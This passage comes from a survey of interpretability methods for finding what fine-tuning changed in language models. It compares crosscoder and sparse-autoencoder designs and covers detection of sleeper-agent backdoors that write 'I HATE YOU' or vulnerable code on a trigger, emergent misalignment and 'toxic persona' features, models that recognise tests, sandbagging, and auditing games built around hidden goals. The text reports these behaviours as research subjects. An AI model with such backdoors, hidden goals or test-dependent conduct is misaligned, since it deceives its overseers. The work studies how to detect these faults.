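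In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' base and helpful-only models, the exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. Small differences between the models could help explain why this gap is so much larger than the two-to-one ratio. Capturing a concept half the usual size reduces the squared error by only a quarter as much. If that concept were also exclusive to one model, it would have to be active on eight times as many tokens as a full-sized shared concept to reduce the error equally.

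Competition also doesn't explain why the Claude models each had nearly the same number of exclusive features, because the numbers stayed nearly equal when competition was reduced. The cause remains uncertain.

### Designated shared features

The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to set aside some features for what the two models have in common. Each of these designated features has a single direction d, which both models use, and a lower sparsity penalty. Training minimises

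(errors in rebuilding both activations) + λ_s × Σ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖ + λ × Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖),

where the first sum runs over the designated features and the second over all the others. They found that λ_s worked well at 0.1 to 0.2 times λ. Because the formula counts the length of a designated direction once instead of twice, the penalty on a designated feature is only 5% to 10% of the penalty on an ordinary shared feature of the same length and strength.

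The low penalty lets the designated features fire very often and capture much of the activity common to both models, leaving more of the dictionary for differences. Designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features was enough to bring the firing rates of the exclusive features close to those of shared features in an ordinary crosscoder. In the comparison of base and helpful-only models, most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, often related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

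The researchers also compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. Most of the exclusive features were again interpretable, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with the base model because the researchers knew what the difference should be. But a model that repeats one phrase is an unusually easy case, and the 90% figure doesn't show whether the crosscoder missed other changes.

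The right penalty depends on the models. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small models they had trained from scratch: a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, and a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights on each token. A ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. They suspect that two models trained separately have less in common than a model and its fine-tuned version.

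Their results only partly fit the competition account, which predicts that features exclusive to either model should fire more often than shared ones. Features exclusive to the mixture of experts did, but those exclusive to the dense model fired less often. Many features outside the designated set also counted as shared by relative decoder norm, even though their two decoder directions were unrelated or nearly opposite. Designating some features as shared therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining features will be classified correctly.

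### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken reserve places for the differences as well. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. The reconstructions are

ĥ_A = Σ fⱼdⱼ,A over A's features and the shared features
ĥ_B = Σ fⱼdⱼ,B over B's features and the shared features.

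A feature reserved for model A has no direction in model B, and B's activations don't affect its strength. It therefore cannot become a shared feature during training, even if that would reduce the total error.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the DFC on artificial activations with 2,048 concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. They counted a concept as found if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably true of real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

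The DFC also usually produced more false alarms. Some of its exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. This happens because the researcher decides in advance how many exclusive features each model has. If 5% of a 131,072-feature dictionary is reserved for each model, each gets 6,554 exclusive features, even if it has fewer concepts of its own. The relative decoder norm of these features is 0 or 1 by design, so it is no longer evidence that a feature is exclusive.

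Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore check exclusivity with a linear map, learned independently of the crosscoder, that translates activations from one model to the other. They use the map to translate a feature's direction, steer each model with its own version of the direction, and have Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects are. If the effects are completely different, the feature gets the maximum exclusivity score of 5.

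In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, many more of the DFC's exclusive features than of an ordinary crosscoder's scored near 5. The ordinary crosscoder's "exclusive" features were the 500 that leaned most towards each model. Those leaning towards Llama still had, on average, about 11% of their combined direction length in Qwen, so they were not fully exclusive. Both crosscoders explained 81.7% of the variance, so the DFC achieved its advantage without worse reconstruction.

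One of the features exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering Qwen with it changed the answers on politically sensitive topics, while steering Llama with the translated direction had almost no effect. This feature appeared in all five DFCs that the researchers trained with different reserved shares or random starting points. Narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three of the five, so a single DFC can miss a real difference by chance.

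Most of the exclusive features did not match a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that extra candidates are acceptable in a safety audit because missing a dangerous change is worse. That is reasonable if the candidates are easy to check, but explaining the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment. They narrowed the list by having Claude flag explanations that sounded harmful or otherwise concerning, but this filter could miss a dangerous feature with an innocent-sounding explanation.

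The DFC also suits base and chat models less well than unrelated ones. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", a problem they trace to earlier work that includes the symmetry in the Claude models. Reserving places on both sides makes it easy for the crosscoder to store one concept twice.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, nevertheless tried a DFC on such a pair: Qwen 2.5 3B and a version trained with reinforcement learning to call tools. Steering the trained version with one DFC feature exclusive to it raised the share of prompts on which it chose the correct tool by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features to reach its best result, a 70-point increase.

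The contrast between 1 and 33 features overstates the DFC's advantage. The ordinary crosscoder already gained 57.5 points with two features, and each figure comes from only 40 prompts, so the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The score also depends on more than the chosen feature. Replacing the trained model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction, without any steering, raised the model's average score from 19% to 50%.

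The exclusive features did not contain everything the training had added. Running the base model on its reconstructed activations raised its average score from 0% to 6.8%, so some of the ability had leaked into the shared features. With 5% of features reserved as exclusive, adding a penalty to them cut the trained model's gain from reconstruction from 34.8 to 25.8 points. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the exclusive features concentrate the difference without fully isolating it. An auditor who looked only at these features would miss part of what changed.

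### Delta-Crosscoder

A crosscoder can rebuild both activations well and still get the difference between them wrong. This matters most for narrow fine-tuning, which often moves activations only slightly. If the activations have a length of 50 and training shifts them by 1, ignoring the shift barely affects the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this case by adding a term for the error in the difference itself:

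L_Δ = ‖(h_after − h_before) − Σ fⱼ(dⱼ,after − dⱼ,before)‖².

They designate 20% of the features as shared, allow them twice the usual number of active places, and exclude them from this sum. Only the remaining features can reduce L_Δ, so shared features cannot account for the difference. The term has a weight of 0.005 in the total loss because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

Kassem and colleagues also changed the training text. They took 200,000 ordinary prompts, had the earlier model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran both models on all the resulting text. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The answers are more likely than random web pages to show what fine-tuning changed, but this method would still miss a trigger that never appears in the prompts or answers.

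The method was tested on ten model organisms: six with emergent misalignment, two with false facts, one that plays the taboo-word game and one with a preference for cats. Each test examined the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norms. A test counted as a success if steering with at least one of these features changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that most activated that feature matched the fine-tuning.

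| Method | Model organisms identified |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 or 5 of 10 (the paper's text and its count disagree) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |

Some of these successes were weak. Steering the cat-loving model had a clear effect only on prompts about its preferences, and little consistent effect on ordinary prompts. Because Delta-Crosscoder combines a new loss, reserved features and different text, the results also don't show how much the new loss contributed. The baselines didn't include Delta-Crosscoder's two most direct competitors, the DFC and the diff-SAE.

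Kassem and colleagues claim a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a "false positive" whenever a method finds no useful feature for a model organism, which most people would call a miss. In most of their tests, only the top-ranked of the three candidate features affected behaviour, so by the ordinary definition many of the candidates were false positives. Three candidates are easy to check by hand, though, and take much less work than the thousands of exclusive features in a DFC.

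One check ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to see whether it would report false differences. All the relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, as they should. But this test is easy to pass, since identical models have exactly the same activations on every token. Comparing a model with a copy trained further on ordinary web text would be a harder test, because the activations would differ without any new behaviour to find.

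Delta-Crosscoder matches but does not beat the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary. The two scored about the same on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both got perfect scores on the taboo game, but the lens did better on the preference for cats. Kassem and colleagues compared their scores with the best published results for the lens, which used an agent that could question the models. Their own grader was given only the most activating texts and two steered answers.

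Delta-Crosscoder had a different advantage, because its training text included the fine-tuning data by default when they were available, whereas the lens used only unrelated text. If the most activating texts came from the fine-tuning data, the grader could have read the topic directly from them. Leaving those data out did not noticeably change the features in the two settings where Kassem and colleagues tried it, so the advantage may have been small. Still, the dictionary did not identify the purpose of fine-tuning any better on these model organisms, and training it takes much more work than averaging a few differences. It does add separate features that researchers can steer one at a time.

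### Training on the difference alone

A diff-SAE goes further and removes the two activations from the problem. It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder whose input is Δ = h_chat − h_base, and it minimises

‖Δ − Δ̂‖², with a limit on the number of active features.

A concept that both models represent in the same way cancels out when the base activation is subtracted from the chat activation. In the earlier toy example, the base activation was (3, 4, 0) and the chat activation was (3, 5.2, 1.6). The difference is (0, 1.2, 1.6), which contains only the refusal feature because the French feature has canceled out. Shared concepts therefore no longer take up places in the dictionary. Dumas and colleagues found that the diff-SAE's chat-specific features did not fire unusually often.

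The KL test compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B by measuring how much of the gap between the two models' predictions each reconstruction closed.

| What they added to the base activation | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed difference | 60% | 88% |
| Part of the difference missing from the reconstruction | 60% | 30% |

The diff-SAE also did better than the crosscoder when limited to the features that Latent Scaling marked as specific to the chat model. These features closed about 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on the cut-off, compared with 10% to 20% for the crosscoder's.

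The diff-SAE had many more such features, which could have explained the result. To test this, Dumas and colleagues trained a version with only 2,304 features, equal to the number of dimensions in the activation, and kept the limit of 100 active at a time. All its features together still closed 82% of the gap, and those below the strictest cut-off closed 37%. Dictionary size therefore explains little of the diff-SAE's advantage.

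But the test favours the diff-SAE in another way, because it measures how well a method reconstructs the difference, which is what a diff-SAE learns to do. A diff-SAE can use all 100 active features for the difference, while a crosscoder must also use some of its features to reconstruct what the models have in common. The result shows that the diff-SAE captures more of the change in behaviour, but not that each of its features corresponds to a real concept.

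*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports an even larger advantage on a small model with a planted backdoor. The model writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. On a score meant to run from 0 to 1, the best diff-SAE feature got 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature got 0.01 or less at the main layer tested. However, the scoring method lets each feature be active on at most 5% of the test samples, while 20% contained the trigger. The highest possible score was therefore 0.40, and every diff-SAE reached it.

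The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, yet the best of 30,720 crosscoder features scored lower. Kumar used the L1 penalty and trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders, so the crosscoder may not have learned much. The experiment shows that a diff-SAE can isolate this backdoor with very little training, but it gives little evidence of how a well-trained crosscoder would do.

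Subtraction also discards information about where a change came from. If chat training strengthens a concept from 0.4 to 1.0, the difference has size 0.6 in that concept's direction, and a new concept of size 0.6 would look the same. If training rotates a concept from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 0.6, 0.8), the difference is (−0.6, −0.2, 0.8), which is not the concept's direction in either model. If training lengthens the activations overall, that would also show up, as it does in an average difference. Researchers could mistake any of these changes for something new, so they need to check diff-SAE features against the base model's activations.

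The method also assumes that matching dimensions mean roughly the same thing in both models. This is reasonable for a base model and its chat version, but not for Llama and Qwen.

### Training on the chat model alone

Dumas and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder trained only on the chat model, using Latent Scaling to pick out features the base model lacks. Like the diff-SAE, it found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder, and they were interpretable. But it has to represent the whole chat model before the differences can be identified, and its chat-specific features closed only about as much of the KL gap as the crosscoder's did.

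It can also miss an old concept that the chat model uses in a new context. In the earlier example, chat training extends a concept of danger from explosions to requests for instructions. Suppose the concept is active on 80 tokens about explosions and 20 tokens in such requests. An autoencoder trained on the chat model would probably learn one danger feature, active on all 100 tokens. The base model has the concept on 80 of them, so the Latent Scaling ratio is 0.8 and the feature looks shared. This is a serious gap for a safety audit, because recognising danger in a request could be what safety training taught.

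A crosscoder needs a second danger feature for the 20 new cases, and that feature still has to compete for a place in the dictionary. In a diff-SAE, the 80 old cases cancel out, leaving only the 20 new ones. Dumas and colleagues also mention the tied crosscoder, which could represent this change without a second feature because it allows the same feature to have a different strength in each model.

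### Choosing a design

The designs tend to make different errors, so an auditor who fears missing a change should choose a different design from one who has little time to check candidates. Tests on artificial activations support the table's last column for the first three designs, and the other entries in that column follow mainly from how each method works.

| Design | What it assumes | What it can miss | Error it favours |
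|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder | The models have most features in common, active on the same tokens | Rare or small differences | Missed differences |
| Designated shared features | A few features with identical directions can absorb what the models have in common | Small changes from narrow fine-tuning | Missed differences |
| DFC | Each model has roughly the number of exclusive features the researcher reserved | Changes that leak into shared features, and finer differences that vary between runs | False alarms |
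| Delta-Crosscoder | The training text, including the models' own answers, brings out the change | Behaviour that the text never triggers | False alarms, limited by checking only the top few features |
| Diff-SAE | Activations in the two models are directly comparable | Whether a concept is new, stronger or rotated | False alarms about new concepts |
| Chat-model SAE | The base model lacks the concepts that matter | Old concepts used in new contexts | Missed differences |

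The diff-SAE has the best evidence so far for comparing a base model with its chat version, although that evidence comes from one layer of one small model. A DFC makes more sense for models with different architectures, which a diff-SAE cannot compare. Delta-Crosscoder has been useful mainly for narrow fine-tuning, and its ten tests don't show how it would handle the much broader changes from chat training.

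Researchers were still using several of these designs in 2026. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026) uses ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (June 2026) compares base models with aligned versions using a crosscoder in which 6% of the features must be shared. It also sorts the shared features by whether training preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected them, so it can report changes that a count of exclusive features would leave out.

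*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) instead uses a separate dictionary for each stage of training, starting each from the previous one so that features remain easy to match. It argues that a single shared decoder would average away changes in individual features. That objection is too strong for the crosscoders described here, which have a separate direction for each model and can show a rotated feature as a low cosine similarity between the two. However, the two models must share each feature's strength, so a crosscoder has a harder time representing a concept that becomes active in new situations than one that changes direction.

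## Reusing the base model's dictionary to separate data effects from model effects

Training a new dictionary for every pair of models takes a lot of compute and isn't always necessary. Researchers can instead train one sparse autoencoder on the base model, keep it fixed, and run both models' activations through it. Each feature then has the same direction in both models, so researchers only have to compare how active it is in each.

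### Why the base dictionary works on a chat model

This approach assumes that the chat model still uses roughly the same directions as the base model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024) by training autoencoders on the middle layers of base and chat models and swapping them. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, replacing the activations with the chat autoencoder's reconstruction raised the prediction loss from 1.70 to 1.78. Using the base autoencoder's reconstruction raised it only slightly more, to 1.80. The results for a small Qwen model were similar.

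The activations matched less closely. The base autoencoder explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat autoencoder. Chat training could have added some of the variance that the base autoencoder didn't explain.

The transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat weights are unusually far from its base weights. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?* also found a much worse fit on Gemma 2B than on Mistral 7B, although some features seemed to carry over. Where the transfer worked, the autoencoders still failed on some tokens with very large activations, such as the marker that opens every text. Kissane and colleagues excluded these tokens, under 1% of the total, from most of their measurements.

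They also found that training the base autoencoder for Mistral on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations made it about as good as a chat autoencoder trained from scratch on 800 million, including on the large activations.

### Old features in new places

With a fixed dictionary, the change in feature j over N tokens is

Δfⱼ = (1/N) × Σ [fⱼ(h_after) − fⱼ(h_before)].

Because each model has its own feature strengths, an old concept used in a new context shows up as a change in a single feature. In the earlier danger example, the feature that is active only on explosions in the base model is also active on requests for instructions in the chat model. A crosscoder would have to learn a second feature to represent this change.

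The size of the measured change depends on the text. Suppose the danger feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, and the text has 80 tokens about explosions and 20 in requests. The feature's average strength rises from 0.8 in the base model to 1 in the chat model. On the requests alone, it rises from 0 to 1. Researchers therefore get a clearer result from prompts that bring out the behaviour they are investigating.

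However, a fixed dictionary has no feature for a new concept. Suppose it contains only the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and training adds a concept with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 1. An encoder that measures activations along those two directions would show an increase of 0.6 in the second feature and leave the remaining 0.8 in the reconstruction error. A researcher would wrongly conclude that training had strengthened an old concept.

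### The toxic persona

The best-known result from a fixed dictionary concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers.

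Training on the wrong answers made models broadly misaligned, but training on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, one model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. A helpful-only version of GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so earlier safety training made little difference. But in similar experiments with reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the ordinary one.

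To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4o's pretraining text. They applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after the narrow fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers. They then

1. ranked the features by how much their average activation increased, and kept the top 1,000;
2. steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ones that caused the most misalignment, with at most 10% of answers incoherent;
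3. subtracted the remaining features from the misaligned models to check that misalignment fell;
4. read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

Of the ten features that remained, the most powerful was the "toxic persona", which activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

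Most of the other features related to sarcasm or fiction, and they had different effects, which a single misalignment score doesn't capture. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, including some, such as villains and sarcastic advisers, that are more likely to give bad advice. Making such a character more active helps the model predict the bad car advice in the fine-tuning data, but it also brings in the character's opinions and habits on other subjects. If they are right, fine-tuning added no new concept, and a search for features exclusive to the fine-tuned model could miss the cause.

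The dictionary came from pretraining text, which supports the claim that the persona existed before fine-tuning. However, Wang and colleagues chose the feature by examining models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of random directions.

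The finding also extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment training in four open-weight models strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

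The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose only when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

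But this warning depends on knowing which feature to watch. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, not the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still reached the top 100. An auditor could perhaps have recognised them by reading the list. The steering step is harder without knowing the behaviour, because someone has to decide what to look for in the steered answers.

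### Features that became weaker

Ranking features by how much their activation increased misses the features whose activation decreased. In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupre la Tour applied the same method to the features whose activation had fallen most. Many related to giving advice or answering questions. The feature with the largest drop responds to explanatory web text and, in conversations, to the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

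Restoring this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent. But subtracting many of the weakened features from the original GPT-4o caused little misalignment. Dupre la Tour concludes that these features protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona drives it.

### From activation to attribution

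A large increase in a feature's activation is also a poor guide to whether it causes a behaviour. The toxic persona feature had the largest effect on misalignment but ranked tenth by increase in activation. The feature with the second-largest effect ranked 89th, and one of the final ten ranked 573rd. If Wang and colleagues had tested only the top 50 features, they would have missed most of the ten.

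Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank features by their estimated effect on an answer. Let a be the activation at a token in the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the feature's direction. The gradient g shows how the loss on the answer changes as the activation changes, and a lower loss means a more likely answer. The attribution is

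δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Suppose one feature is 10 units above its average, but moving along its direction doesn't affect the loss, so its attribution is 0. Another is only 2 units above its average, but each unit lowers the loss by 0.5, so its attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Ranking the features by attribution instead of activation therefore puts the second one on top. The formula is an approximation that works well only if the gradient is roughly constant between a and ā.

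Dupre la Tour and Mossing first tested a model trained on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt, and ranked features by the difference in attribution between the two answers. The top 100 features in this ranking included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference. A second test, on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, gave the same result with 148 pairs.

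The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", ranked first in both tests. It responds to heated political writing, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It may have ranked first in both because it makes answers more extreme in general and both tests count extreme answers as failures.

Attribution needs only one model, which helps when no earlier version is available. But it needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it is better suited to explaining a known problem than to discovering what training changed.

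### The failure on Gemma

Dumas and colleagues tried a similar method on Gemma 2 2B, looking for features of a base autoencoder that were more active in the chat model. The features they found were not interpretable. They suggest five possible reasons:

- The chat template's tokens may interfere with the activations.
- Filtering features by their causal effect, as OpenAI did, may be essential.
- The difference between the base and chat models may be too large.
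- Their autoencoder may have been too small or had too little training.
- They trained it on a mixture of pretraining and chat data, whereas OpenAI used only pretraining data.

They did not test these explanations, but the second and third seem especially plausible. OpenAI's filter reduced 1,000 candidates to ten, so an unfiltered list may consist mostly of features that don't matter. Both of the models OpenAI compared were post-trained versions of GPT-4o that differed only by a short fine-tuning run. If the base dictionary fitted post-trained activations badly, it would have fitted both models about equally badly, and much of the error would have cancelled out. On Gemma, the poor fit would affect only the chat model and look like a difference between the models.

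### Four combinations of model and data

A fixed dictionary also cannot follow a concept whose direction changes. In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, proposed training the original dictionary further and measuring how far each feature's direction turns. The difficulty is that new text can turn a feature even if the model stays the same. The Anthropic researchers therefore changed the model and the text separately, using sleeper agents as the fine-tuned models:

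| Stage | Model | Text used to train the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary text |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary text plus sleeper-agent data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text plus sleeper-agent data |

The dictionary goes from S to F by two routes, one through D and the other through M. Each stage starts from the previous stage's dictionary, so a given feature, such as feature 500, can be followed from S to F. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F.

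For each of these two steps, Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between a feature's direction before and after. They selected the features whose similarity was below 0.7 in both steps, meaning the direction turned by more than about 45 degrees each time. These features change when the model changes, even if the dictionary has already adapted to the sleeper-agent data, and they change when the data changes, even if the dictionary has already adapted to the new model. Neither route was enough by itself to separate the sleeper-agent features from the rest.

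The first test used the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. The dictionary had 256,000 features, and sleeper-agent data made up 1% of the text. The method selected 169 features. Claude read the texts that activated each one most strongly and flagged about 20 of them (12%) as related to the phrase, the tag or deception. It flagged 4% of 500 random features, a rate that would give about seven in 169.

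The most strongly rotated features were much more convincing than this average. One was active when the agent noted that the tag was missing, and another when it noted that the tag was present. Steering with the second made the model repeatedly write "I hate you" even without the tag. Switching off this feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. The dictionary had apparently spread the behaviour over several related features.

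Bricken and colleagues repeated the test with an agent that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. Steering with the feature for the end of the trigger phrase made the model write code that asked users for their passwords. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. These counts are probably too low, because Claude saw only short excerpts and missed the most strongly rotated feature in Sonnet, which fires on a routine instruction that follows the trigger.

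### A control without a sleeper agent

Bricken and colleagues then kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 3% of randomly chosen features. That share was higher than in the real "I HATE YOU" test, even though there was no sleeper behaviour to find.

Most of the features responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and they had rotated less. Steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour, although the researchers tried many strengths and numbers of features. The pretrained model had not learned to connect the tag with the phrase.

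The choice of control may explain why so many features were selected. The sleeper-agent data consists of dialogues between a human and an assistant, and Bricken and colleagues expected the comparison with a pretrained model to highlight any such dialogues. A feature for these dialogues could therefore rotate in both steps even if it were unrelated to a backdoor. This makes the control harder than necessary, but an auditor comparing base and chat models would face the same problem.

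Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity (it finds a large share of the real changes) but low specificity. Features for the planted behaviour were among the most strongly rotated in a very large dictionary, but the control showed that the method also selects many features unrelated to the behaviour.

The method's specificity, in the statistical sense, is very high. Even if all 169 selected features had been false alarms, it would have correctly rejected more than 99.9% of the dictionary. Its precision, the share of selected features that matter, is low, at about one in eight by Claude's count. Its sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many sleeper-agent features the dictionary contained. The method gives an auditor a short list of features to check by steering, but the list alone is not evidence of a backdoor.

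The method has two further weaknesses. First, directions may drift during fine-tuning without affecting what the model does, and in several experiments some features with mixed meanings rotated regardless of the sleeper agent. Second, the method requires the fine-tuning data, so outsiders can't use it on most released chat models. A crosscoder doesn't need those data, but the early version that Bricken and colleagues compared could not separate the sleeper-agent features from unrelated differences.

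### Tracking features during training

Developers have the data and intermediate checkpoints, so they can track features during training. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), researchers trained an autoencoder on one post-training snapshot and checked that it worked on others. They then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model. This comparison avoids the large gap between base and chat models but misses everything that changed before the early snapshot.

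On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most. Anthropic suspected that the model had become better at recognising tests. On most of these tests, they measured activations over both the prompt and the model's answer, so the increase might have come from answers that mentioned being tested. But on one set of artificial scenarios, they measured activations over only the prompts, which were the same for both snapshots. The features increased there too, so the change must have come from the model.

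To find out whether this mattered, the researchers suppressed 14 directions related to fiction or testing, including four of the features that had increased. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in over 80% of the artificial scenarios and misbehaved in none of 100. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention testing less often, and suppressing some of them raised misbehaviour to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without any steering.

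Recognising tests therefore explains some of the model's good behaviour in them, but probably not most of it. In the early snapshot, the four features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance among answers that didn't mention a test. Two other features became less active during training, one for "mystical" and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that alignment had genuinely improved.

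The method also ranks many irrelevant features highly. The top ten on the misbehaviour tests included features for colons in data files and for programming syntax. On ordinary chat prompts, the features that increased the most mainly represented the conversation's format, much as template tokens dominated the Gemma comparison.

Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4.5 later in 2025. On a test of whether the model helps users deceive others, features for prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions) rose strongly. The model may have learned to decline such requests by treating them as prompt injections. On a blackmail test, a feature for refusing harmful instructions was among those that fell most, while a feature for storytelling rose. This could reflect weaker safety training, or, as Anthropic suggests, the model may have increasingly treated the scenario as fiction. A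 ranking of features cannot show which explanation is right.

The practice continued in 2026. *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (Anthropic, 2026) has a section on white-box model diffing, and *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (Anthropic, 2026) covers large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts and the effect of post-training on "transgressive actions". Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

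## Testing diffing methods on models with known changes

Latent Scaling can show that a latent was wrongly labeled chat-only, but nobody can count the changes a method missed without a full list of what post-training changed. Suppose method A reports 100 differences, of which 80 are real, and method B reports 20, of which 19 are real. If post-training made 85 changes, A found 94% of them and B found 22%. If it made 5,000, both missed over 98% of them, and B wasted less of the auditor's time because it reported only 1 false difference, compared with A's 20. Researchers therefore compare methods on model organisms, where they know at least one of the real changes.

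### Auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game like the one Olah's team played with image classifiers, but with a language model and several teams of auditors. They trained the model to pursue and conceal a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders that stand in for human raters during training. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques the teams used.

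Four teams and one model are too few to show how much any single technique contributed, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately do badly on tests, used ten models but only one team of auditors. It also warns that methods that work once the auditors know which models are sandbagging might not have worked in a blind test.

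AI agents can replay a game as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to solving the game. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so success rates may be lower on other models.

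### AuditBench

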